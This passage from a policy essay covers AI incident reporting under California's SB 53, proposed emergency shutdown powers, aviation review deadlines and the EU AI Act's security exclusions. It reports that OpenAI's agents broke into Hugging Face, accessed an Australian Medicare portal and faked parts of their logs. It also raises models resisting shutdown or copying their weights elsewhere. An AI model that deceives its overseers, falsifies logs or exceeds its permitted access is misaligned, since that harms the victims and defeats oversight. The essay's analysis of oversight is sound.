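Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a developer often can't settle these questions without the information that a report is supposed to produce. For example, if OpenAI discovered the incident no later than 21 July, its 15 days ran out by 5 August, but the public didn't learn about the faked logs until late August. Unless OpenAI already knew about them, it could have decided in good faith by the deadline that no deception had occurred, then found evidence of deception a few weeks later.

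### Whether OpenAI filed a report

California's Office of Emergency Services has set up a secure portal for these reports. At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, whether any had come in. Snow did not say yes or no, but answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committee that the known incidents came to light through voluntary public disclosure, not because of a legal duty.

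A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither official mentioned a filing from OpenAI, but one could exist without being public, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

It is also unclear how the office reached its view. When Bauer-Kahan went through the thresholds with Snow, she listed the developer's size, death or injury to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both lists leave out deception, the one category that might apply. If the office relied on a similar list, it never checked whether the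 breach fell into that category.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have triggered his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Neither his statement nor Bonta's lawsuit establishes that SB 53 covered the breach. The lawsuit's first page cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 has its own penalties, so Bonta had a reason to rely on it if he thought the duty to report was clear. But he may have preferred broader laws, which let him ask a court to change how OpenAI tests its models.

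The state might not have learned much from a filing, because OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July had already covered most of what the state's short form requires. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took longer to notify the victim in another case. In June 2026 its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September, and acknowledged it at a parliamentary hearing in October. In his complaint, Bonta lists attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, though he names no country in the introduction.

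Between 10 and 40 days passed from discovery to notice, depending on which day in August OpenAI found out. Even the shortest delay would have missed a 72-hour deadline. The delay would also have missed California's 15-day deadline unless OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. But California's deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a report under SB 53 would have gone to an office in California, not to the Australian government.

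The delay matters because an operator that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't close the gap, check what the agents saw or warn patients until the developer tells it. Hugging Face spotted its intruder itself and could start repairs immediately. At least 72 days passed between the access to the Medicare portal and the notice to the government. OpenAI may not have known about the access for most of that time. Only the last 10 to 40 days are a delay in disclosure.

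### Why the state heard so little

A developer may fail to report an incident because it falls below the legal threshold, because the developer is still investigating, or because it considers the information too dangerous to share. Each reason calls for a different change in the law, so the right change depends on which reason the evidence supports.

The threshold is the best-supported explanation for the apparent lack of a mandatory report on Hugging Face. The responsible office gave this explanation, and Arnold and Llerena reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion from the text alone.

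The unfinished investigation explains part of the delay in releasing details. Lindsay told the August hearing that he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident while the company was completing its investigation, and he offered to return to the question afterwards. OpenAI published its technical report later that month, so by September this reason mostly no longer applied to the Hugging Face breach. An unfinished investigation may also explain some of the delay in the Medicare case, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI was still checking facts or had finished and waited.

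There is little evidence for a security reason. Lindsay discussed technical details of the failure in a public hearing, which would be surprising if the company thought the subject too dangerous to discuss. The questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood review were mostly about its own performance. Revealing how well a company responded to warning signs may embarrass it but would rarely help an attacker.

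The redactions in the messages OpenAI gave Bonta are harder to assess. OpenAI may have removed passages to protect security, but it could also have been protecting legal advice, other companies' information or its own position in a likely lawsuit. In the introduction to his complaint, Bonta does not give the grounds for the redactions. Whatever the reason, SB 53's redaction clause does not cover answers to a subpoena.

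Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack. The company didn't report it then, when a report could have done the most good, and SB 53 didn't require it to because the behaviour had not yet hurt anyone.

### A short notice first, a full report later

Arnold and Llerena propose reporting in two stages when a fast, detailed report would get in the way of containing an incident. The developer would first send a simple notice that something had happened, then a thorough report once it had resolved the incident or when officials asked for one. Cybersecurity law already uses reporting in stages.

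The proposal deals well with unfinished investigations. Engineers trying to shut down runaway agents shouldn't have to stop and write a long report, but somebody else at the company can send three sentences. The first notice would have to be simpler than California's current form, which requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Lindsay could not answer that question on 10 August, almost three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Developers should have to include only what they know in a first notice, and the law should provide that sending one is not an admission of anything.

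The two-stage timetable would have sped up reporting of the Hugging Face breach only slightly, because OpenAI roughly followed it anyway, publishing a short account on 21 July and a long one in late August. The state would have gained a right to the second report, including answers to questions that the outside reviewers agreed not to examine. Arnold and Llerena list several of these, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it alerted those affected. In the Medicare case, if the law had also required a copy for the victim, a notice within 72 hours of discovery would have arrived at least a week earlier than the real one, and possibly more than a month earlier.

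Two-stage reporting does not change the threshold for reporting, so a developer with no duty to report an incident has no duty to send a short notice of it either. A faster deadline doesn't change the threshold either. The experts Newsom convened recommended 48 hours, which would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case without the wider definition they also recommended. According to *congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, a federal bill called FRONTIER would make both changes, with a 72-hour deadline and four triggers, three of which require no harm.

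Arnold and Llerena would also widen the definition to cover model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and other events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose a security failure. They would keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. The two-stage design makes a broad reporting duty easier to justify, because the first step takes ten minutes.

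If OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, several developers could send the state hundreds of notices, many of them about trivial events. A small office can manage this by sorting the short notices and asking for full reports on the worrying ones. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic and aggregated reporting for less urgent matters. A more serious problem is that companies might define "loss of control" more strictly in their internal records to avoid reporting. Addressing this probably requires auditors who can look at the underlying logs.

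A security exemption would start to matter with the second report. A first notice contains almost nothing that could help an attacker, but a full report might explain how a model defeated its controls. If the law allowed a developer to redact that part even from the regulator, the regulator would be left with only the short notice. Arnold and Llerena's timetable also has a weakness, because the developer would usually decide when an incident is "resolved". A legislature that adopts the proposal should therefore set a deadline for the full report, perhaps 60 days after the notice, and require the developer to give the regulator an unredacted copy in confidence.

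## Emergency shutdown orders: acting first and reporting afterwards

Even if California officials had learned of the Hugging Face attack during it, they could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents, because state law gives them no such power. In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report published on 16 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended creating that power. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendation would take effect only if the legislature made it law.

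Normally a developer reports, an official considers the report, and the developer can respond before the official acts. With an emergency order, the official acts within hours. The developer, a judge and the public learn the reasons afterwards, but they may never learn the secret ones.

### How the proposed power would work

UA.News reported that state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The developer would have to act first. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes the state's power as a fallback for when a developer cannot or will not contain the danger.

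The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

Several measures are less drastic than a full shutdown. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would prepare plans with their cloud providers for stopping a training run, disabling autonomous agents or restricting access to a system. If a model is dangerous only when it runs as an agent with internet access, officials would have to cut that access and leave the rest of the service running.

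A statute would need at least three provisions. The first would name the official who signs the order, since the governor's announcement gives the power only to "the state". The second would set a date on which an order lapses unless renewed, because otherwise it lasts as long as officials think the danger does. The third would define a developer's failure to act. CalMatters describes the power as applying when companies refuse to act, but OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents in July, and a company can't refuse to stop something it doesn't know about. The wording "cannot or will not" is better than "refuse", and "has not" would be better still.

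### How the state would find out in time

Officials can't use a shutdown power in an emergency they don't know about. Wiblin writes that the agency therefore combined its 48-hour reporting deadline with a duty to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The commentary, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, strongly supports the plan.

But 48 hours is a long time in an emergency. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI learned of it, so even a report filed on time would have reached the state too late to prevent the break-in. Licensed outside verifiers would provide better early warning, because they would test models continuously and give the state unredacted findings. Wiblin says they would have full access to the people and information they need, but warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in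 depth.

Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. An independent evaluator would check the shutdown plan, and the developer would have to test how it might fail if the model resists, if the model copies its weights to another server, or if an outsider gets into the shutdown controls. The plan would be among the most sensitive safety documents because it tells an attacker, or a model, which controls to disable, so the developer would have good grounds to redact nearly all of it from any published version. The state would therefore need the evaluator's unredacted findings to avoid taking the plan on trust.

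No plan of this kind can recall a model already running on servers the developer doesn't control. Al Bayan reports that the agency acknowledged this difficulty. If anyone can download a model's weights, an order could stop the developer's own service and future releases, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### From SB 1047 to the new legislature

The shutdown requirement goes back to the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", hire an auditor every year from 2026, and let the attorney general see their unredacted safety protocols. The bill also defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, so an incident could qualify before anyone was hurt. However, developers would have kept control of the shutdown, and an attorney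 general who wanted to force one would have had to go to court.

Newsom agreed in his veto message that safety protocols were necessary but objected that SB 1047 might curtail innovation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined SB 53, it quoted his call for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The committee noted that SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown ability, while SB 53 only required disclosure. In September, after this year's attacks, Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend how the state could require a kill switch.

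A proposed ballot measure would have gone further than either bill. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a new California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members, who could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a system's capabilities. Fines could reach 20% of a company's California revenue. The official title and summary, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), is dated 4 February 2026, and state law gave the measure's backers 180 days from then, until 3 August, to collect signatures. It is unclear whether they collected enough, but state officials still had no shutdown power in November.

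As of 4 December 2026, the new legislature had not yet met, so nobody had introduced a bill for the power there. Newsom had said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. But the old session ended on 30 November and every pending bill died with it, according to a legislative expert in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new legislature was to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day the new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office.

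Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). In the meantime, Newsom planned an executive order so that agencies could begin their administrative work. An executive order can speed up preparations, but it can't give officials powers over private companies that the legislature hasn't granted. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

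When a law takes effect depends on how it is passed. Wolffe reports that a law passed in a special session would take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends, which matches the state constitution's 91-day rule. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

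### What a halt should leave on record

A developer can halt its own model at any time, for any reason, without court approval. SB 53 rarely requires a report unless serious harm has occurred, so the state is least likely to learn of the halts that prevent such harm. The proposed duty to report every loss of control would change this.

The developer's record should let an outsider reconstruct the decision by showing what raised the alarm and when, who decided, what they stopped and what they left running, and why they later thought it safe to restart. The developer should also keep a copy of the model, its instructions and the logs before anyone alters the system, because retraining a model can destroy the behaviour that investigators need to study. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, so at least one copy should be stored where the model can't write to it. Saving a copy also makes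 the halt reversible, which matters if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own.

A state order interferes with someone else's business, so it needs to give reasons as well as facts. The official should sign it, identify the legal trigger, explain why each milder measure would not have been enough, and list the evidence. If some of the evidence is classified, the list should still show that it exists, which agency supplied it, and who in the state government has read it. Otherwise, an investigator six months later can't tell whether the order was based on secret evidence or none.

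Both records are easier to judge against a standard fixed in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper about China's emergency system, proposes that developers announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, what results would trigger a response and which security measures would follow. An official who halts a model after it crosses an announced threshold can much more easily answer a charge of acting arbitrarily.

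### Deadlines and review in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had the power to act first. When it suspends or revokes a certificate, such as an airline's permission to operate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order applies immediately, but section 44709 of title 49 of the United States Code sets a strict timetable:

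- The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the board whether there really is an emergency.
- The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold while the appeal continues.
- The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the loser can then go to court.

California's proposal gives a court the role that the board has in aviation, and a court is at least as independent. But the proposal seems to lack a timetable. A judge with a full calendar might take weeks over an injunction, and an order nobody has reviewed for three weeks is no longer a brief emergency measure. The legislature could copy aviation's 48-hour and five-day limits almost word for word.

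The FAA can also ground an entire type of aircraft, which is closer to halting a model that millions of people use. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. The order still allowed flights without passengers to move aircraft for storage or repair, which is a good example of a less restrictive measure. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months. A halt that long would outlast the commercial life of many AI models, so a developer would gain very little from winning an appeal after a year.

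Aviation also separates the agency that gives the order from the one that reviews it. Under California's plan, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate every order afterwards. If it also issued the orders or advised on them, it would be investigating its own work. The legislature could avoid this by giving the investigation to another body, such as the state auditor.

### Hour by hour: a halt based on partly classified evidence

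Suppose California has enacted the recommendations, and a developer sells AI agents that handle office work for thousands of companies. The outside verifier notices some agents copying customers' passwords. The developer cuts off the agents it can identify and keeps the service running. Meanwhile, a federal intelligence agency has learned, from a source it wants to protect, that other agents running on the same model have entered an electricity company's control network. The agency classifies this information as Secret and tells the only state official with a suitable clearance, who also has the authority to sign an emergency order.

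The official asks the developer to suspend all its agents. The developer refuses because its own logs show a small problem that it has already contained. At hour 7 the official orders the suspension but leaves the ordinary chat service running.

| Time since the alarm | Developer | Judge | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Knows about the stolen passwords | Knows nothing | Receives the verifier's unredacted findings | Knows nothing |
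| Hour 5 | Learns nothing new | Knows nothing | One cleared official learns about the electricity company | Knows nothing |
| Hour 7 | Receives the order, the verifier's findings and notice that other evidence is classified | Knows nothing | Other staff learn of the order, but not the classified reason | Customers notice that their agents have stopped |
| Hour 9 | Sees the state's announcement | Knows nothing | Publishes a short announcement | Learns that the state ordered the halt, and which service it covers |
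| Hour 30 | Hears the state's unclassified case in court | Reads the order, findings and logs, but not the classified report | Learns why the developer thinks the order is wrong | Can follow the open part of the hearing |
| Hour 48 | Files its incident report | Learns nothing new | Reads the developer's account | Cannot obtain the report |
| Day 4 | Receives an unclassified summary mentioning an energy company | Receives the same summary | Clears the summary with the federal agency | Learns nothing new |
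| Day 5 | Finds and fixes the fault | Learns that the order has ended | Lifts the order after the verifier confirms the repair | Learns that the service is back |
| Month 3 | Reads the investigation's findings | May read them too | Updates its guidance | Reads a version without the classified details |

The most harmful delay was between hour 7 and day 4. The developer was best placed to oppose the attackers and could have searched its records for energy companies as soon as it received the order, but for three days it didn't know what to look for. The words "an energy company" would probably not have exposed the source. If an official had prepared a summary with those words along with the order, the emergency might have ended on the first day.

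The judge has a difficult choice at hour 30 because the password thefts are real but may not amount to an imminent catastrophe, and the evidence that would settle the question is missing. A careful judge might leave the order in place for a few days and direct the state to obtain a summary. If the federal agency had classified its report as Top Secret, the state official would normally have lacked the clearance to read it, and California would have been halting a major product based on a federal claim it could not check.

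The public learns about the halt quickly but has to wait longer for the reason. *CA SB53* keeps the developer's incident report confidential. The California Legislature could require the state to publish each order within a day, with only the dangerous details removed. Thousands of customers will already know that something happened, so hiding the order's existence would protect very little.

### The objections

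Officials will make mistakes. A false alarm could stop a service that hospitals and small businesses rely on, and the people who order the halt won't bear the losses. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $55 million a day, so a complete three-day halt would cost it roughly $164 million. If the halt would certainly prevent an event that would do $1 billion of damage, it is worth that cost when the chance of the event is above about 16%. This calculation leaves out losses to customers, which would raise the threshold, and deaths from the event, which would lower it a great deal.

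"Compelling evidence" should mean much more than a 16% chance, so the proposed trigger looks cautious enough for a short, complete halt. It looks less cautious for a long halt, since a month would cost the company about $1.6 billion, which is another reason for an early expiry date. Officials should also have to consider what depends on the model before they stop it, as SB 1047 would have required developers to do for critical infrastructure.

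A developer might argue that the Constitution entitles it to a hearing before the state stops its business. Wiblin lists due process among the most likely legal challenges. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The law in that case let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, and the owner could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days. This prompt review was important to the Court's reasoning, so a shutdown law without deadlines for review would be easier to challenge.

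**A governor could use the shutdown power for political ends.** An official might halt a company's model to punish its executives for opposing a bill, or threaten to do so without ever signing an order. CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president, and any governor would like to be seen stopping a dangerous model. People also use these models to write and to find information, which gives the free-speech argument some force.

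An invented emergency would be harder to sustain if officials needed evidence from a licensed verifier, particularly one the state assigned at random. With a commission like the ballot measure's, one official could act alone for the first 24 hours, but the order would then lapse unless a majority of the seven members confirmed it. Threats to order a shutdown are harder to deal with because they leave no order for a court to review. Requiring officials to record every request to halt a model, including those the developer accepts voluntarily, would help.

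A developer can't rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see, and if the judge can't see it either, the state is in practice the only judge of its own order, whatever the statute says about review. US federal law partly addresses this problem. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company ordered by the president to sell wind farms near a naval site was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. Congress went a little further for American pilots who lose their certificates as alleged security threats. A judge with a clearance reads the classified material in private, and the pilot may receive an unclassified summary.

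These arrangements are harder for a state to copy. Federal judges may read classified evidence because of their office, but a state judge would probably need the federal government's permission. A developer with a constitutional claim could sue state officials in federal court, but the federal government might still refuse to produce the evidence there, and California can't compel it to. The state can limit how long the secrecy counts against the developer. For example, it could let an order rely on classified evidence for five days, after which the unclassified evidence alone would have to justify the order unless a judge had read the whole file.

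## The EU AI Act: national security excluded, sensitive documents inspected on site

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on when police may use a system before anyone has authorised it and how a regulator can read files that must stay secret. California's shutdown proposal leaves both questions open. The Act also excludes national security altogether, so the first step with any system is to establish its purpose.

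The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, border control, recruitment and public services. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

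The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the wording of the main security provisions, but it postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities already have by the relevant date need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

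### What the exclusion covers

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that any person or organisation sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A private contractor that builds software only for a spy agency is therefore exempt, as is the agency. The exclusion appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

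Because this is a scope exclusion, the Act doesn't require anyone to register the system, keep a technical file on it, report an accident with it or disclose that they are relying on the exclusion. In practice, those who rely on it largely decide for themselves whether it applies, since a regulator can't question the purpose of a system it has never heard of. The Act also doesn't define "national security".

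The word "exclusively" matters for the many systems that have both civil and security uses. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, deals with three situations. The preamble doesn't bind the courts, but they use it to interpret the articles.

- A company sells one system for both military and civilian use. The Act applies, and the company must make the system comply.
- Police or a relief agency borrow a military system, even temporarily. The Act applies to that use, and the borrower must make sure the system complies.
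- An intelligence service uses a system sold for civilian purposes. The Act doesn't apply to the service's use, but the company keeps its duties for the civilian product.

A company can avoid the first situation by selling a separate edition to its security customers. The Act does not cover that edition, even if its code is almost identical to the civilian edition's.

The exclusion for security purposes mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. On a plain reading, a developer's duties for a model still apply when an army is among its customers.

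### The dispute over national competence

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, wanted national security excluded too. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-liberties group, proposed a narrower and clearer text in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), but the governments largely got what they wanted.

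Critics object that a government can remove a system from the Act by describing its purpose differently. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* lists invasive ways officials might use AI, such as detecting "irregular travelling patterns" or assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch knew of nobody using AI for these purposes at the time. The Act would apply to such projects, with some secrecy, if they were classed as policing or migration, but would not apply at all if a ministry successfully presented them as national security.

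Governments reply that the EU has no authority to regulate this work. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and Recital 24 relies on that article. Intelligence services also answer to national courts, parliamentary committees and specialist commissions, whose members may know more about the work than an AI regulator would. This argument is convincing for secret operations, but less so for a private company's sale of badly tested software, which the EU regulates in almost every other market.

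Some defence specialists think the exclusion protects armed forces too little. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues that the boundary between civil and military AI is porous at best because the same technology serves both markets, so civil rules will shape what armed forces can buy. That is probably true, but because armed forces share suppliers with civilians, a wider exclusion wouldn't prevent it unless civilian products were also exempt.

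### What the Court of Justice decided in 2020

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on government demands that telecommunications companies keep or hand over records of their customers' communications. In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged orders that made companies send such records in bulk to the UK's security and intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a French digital-rights group and others challenged French and Belgian laws that made companies store everybody's records.

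The Court rejected the governments' argument that Article 4(2) placed the matter outside EU law. It held that a member state isn't exempt from EU law merely because it acted to protect national security. The EU's ePrivacy Directive governs how telecommunications companies process data, including when they do so under a government order. The Court added that the directive doesn't apply when state agencies act directly, without imposing duties on companies.

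The Court then held that the directive does not allow the general and indiscriminate transfer of records to intelligence agencies. Governments may make companies store everybody's records only when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though a government may renew it, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and issue a binding decision.

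These conditions are less demanding in practice than they sound. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified continuing to store everybody's records, as long as the government regularly reassessed the threat. The storage can therefore be renewed for years if the threat persists.

Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that Article 2(3) contradicts this case law and that a future ruling might bring the Act into line with it. The Court seems unlikely to strike out the exclusion, because the 2020 cases interpreted a directive whose text covered private companies, whereas the AI Act expressly excludes them when they work only for security purposes. Striking it out would mean requiring the EU legislature to write a wider law, which is different from preventing a government from evading one that already applies.

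The rulings apply better to the question of who decides what counts as national security. The Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism, and distinguished it from fighting even serious crime. A judge could use that description to reject a ministry's claim that software for investigating burglaries serves national security, or to find that a system with a second, civilian purpose isn't "exclusively" for security. Before a judge could rule on either point, someone would have to learn about the system and bring a case.

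Data protection law also applies in many cases the AI Act excludes. It has its own national security exclusion, which the Court's case law limits, according to the Verfassungsblog essay. A system falls outside EU data protection law if it processes no personal data, such as software that counts tanks in satellite images, or only the data of people outside the EU. The law would still apply to a telecommunications company that screens its European customers' records for an intelligence service.

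The 2020 judgment also covered a French law that allowed the government to make companies do this kind of screening, using automated analysis of traffic data to detect possible terrorists. The Court again required a serious threat and effective review, and it required a person to re-examine any match before the authorities act against somebody. Other EU law therefore provides a few of the safeguards that the AI Act lacks for intelligence work, at least when the state works through a company.

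### Facial recognition before authorisation

Police work and national security are hard to separate in terrorism cases. The Court treats terrorism as a national security matter, but Article 5 of the Act lets police use live facial recognition against it. Police who scan a station for a suspected bomber must follow the Act, while an intelligence service scanning the same crowd may claim the national security exclusion.

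Article 5 bans police from identifying people in public places through live biometric systems, mainly facial recognition, except for three purposes. They may use these systems to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of listed serious offences. National law must permit such use, and a court or an independent authority whose decisions are binding must approve each use beforehand.

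In an urgent case, police may start using the system without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. They may also register the system late in an urgent case, but they must still assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

The 24-hour limit applies to the request for permission, but the Act sets no deadline for the decision. If police apply 23 hours after starting and the judge takes three days, the cameras could run for almost four days before the judge refuses permission. National law can set a deadline for the judge, as American aviation law does for its safety board.

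Deletion after a refusal protects people whose faces police should never have scanned, but it also destroys much of the evidence of what police did. Police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, but the notice leaves out sensitive operational data, meaning police information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A better rule would forbid police to keep or use the material but let the court hold a sealed copy for a limited time in case somebody complains.

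Article 46 covers a different emergency, in which officials want to use a high-risk system that hasn't completed its required checks. A market surveillance authority may authorise this temporarily for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. In an urgent case, police or civil protection services may start using the system first and request authorisation during or after the use, "without undue delay" but with no limit in hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

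The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation under Article 46, again leaving out sensitive operational data, and they have 15 days to object. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 46, but the article has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, because there are few required checks to skip before then.

### A closed register and files that stay with the police

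Providers must register most of the Act's listed high-risk systems in a public EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Article 49 puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and designated national authorities, usually data protection regulators, can read.

Those officials see only a short entry, which gives the provider's name, the system's purpose and whether the system is in use, but not its inputs or operating logic. A police force's own entry also omits the summary of its fundamental-rights assessment, which a hospital or benefits office would have to publish. A regulator can still learn from the register that a system exists and whom to ask about it. This is a large advantage over the national security exclusion, under which systems have no entry.

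A provider that decides its system on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk must register that decision. The Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from these entries, along with the list of countries where the system is on sale. Police entries never included the reasons. Article 49 still refers to the deleted list of countries, apparently by mistake. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

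A regulator needs the technical file to learn how a system works. When a police, immigration or asylum authority has developed a high-risk system itself, Article 78 requires the file to stay on that authority's premises. The regulator may demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read either. Inspectors in some older fields, such as nuclear power, work in a similar way.

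This is a secure channel with an unusually strong right of access. The police can't redact the file or make the inspector wait while they decide what to show. But it depends on the regulator having cleared staff. A small data protection office with one cleared employee could struggle to inspect several forces at once, and the Act has no provision for an office with none.

The clearance rule applies only to systems that an authority develops itself. If a police force buys a system, the company is the provider and holds the technical file, and the regulator can demand it under the ordinary rules. Article 78 still requires the regulator to keep trade secrets and security information confidential. If disclosing confidential information about a police system could endanger security, officials must first consult the police force and the authority that supplied the information, but the article doesn't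 give either a veto.

Providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale, but police customers don't have to give them sensitive operational data for this, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. A provider may therefore learn that its system made an error but not enough about the case to find the cause.

The Omnibus also requires equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities to request documents under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This is simpler for most systems. But Article 78 allows only the market surveillance authority's cleared staff to read the technical file of a police-built system, so an equality body that suspects such a system of racial bias has to rely on their account of the file.

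### Incidents involving general-purpose models

The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and Article 55 places extra duties on their developers. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay".

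A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, turns this phrase into deadlines. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
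| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any safeguards that failed. This system is close to the two-stage reporting that Arnold and Llerena recommend, and much more informative than California's four-item form. The updates also make it harder for a developer to stall by calling an incident unresolved.

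It is less clear whether the Code would have covered the Hugging Face breach. On LawAI's reading, the Act's definition of a serious incident probably excludes it, but the Code's five-day deadline implies that some break-ins count. A developer that wanted to stay silent would rely on the Act, and a regulator would probably respond by citing the Code.

Developers can also cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. One of the two models behind the breach was unreleased. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her view fits the purpose of Article 55 better, because developers often first discover dangerous behaviour during testing. But Article 2(8) is worded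 broadly enough for developers to contest her view in court, and it may let them withhold more from the AI Office than the national security exclusion does.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way. But even following a code creates no presumption of compliance, according to the preamble to the Omnibus.

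### What the public reads and what the AI Office receives

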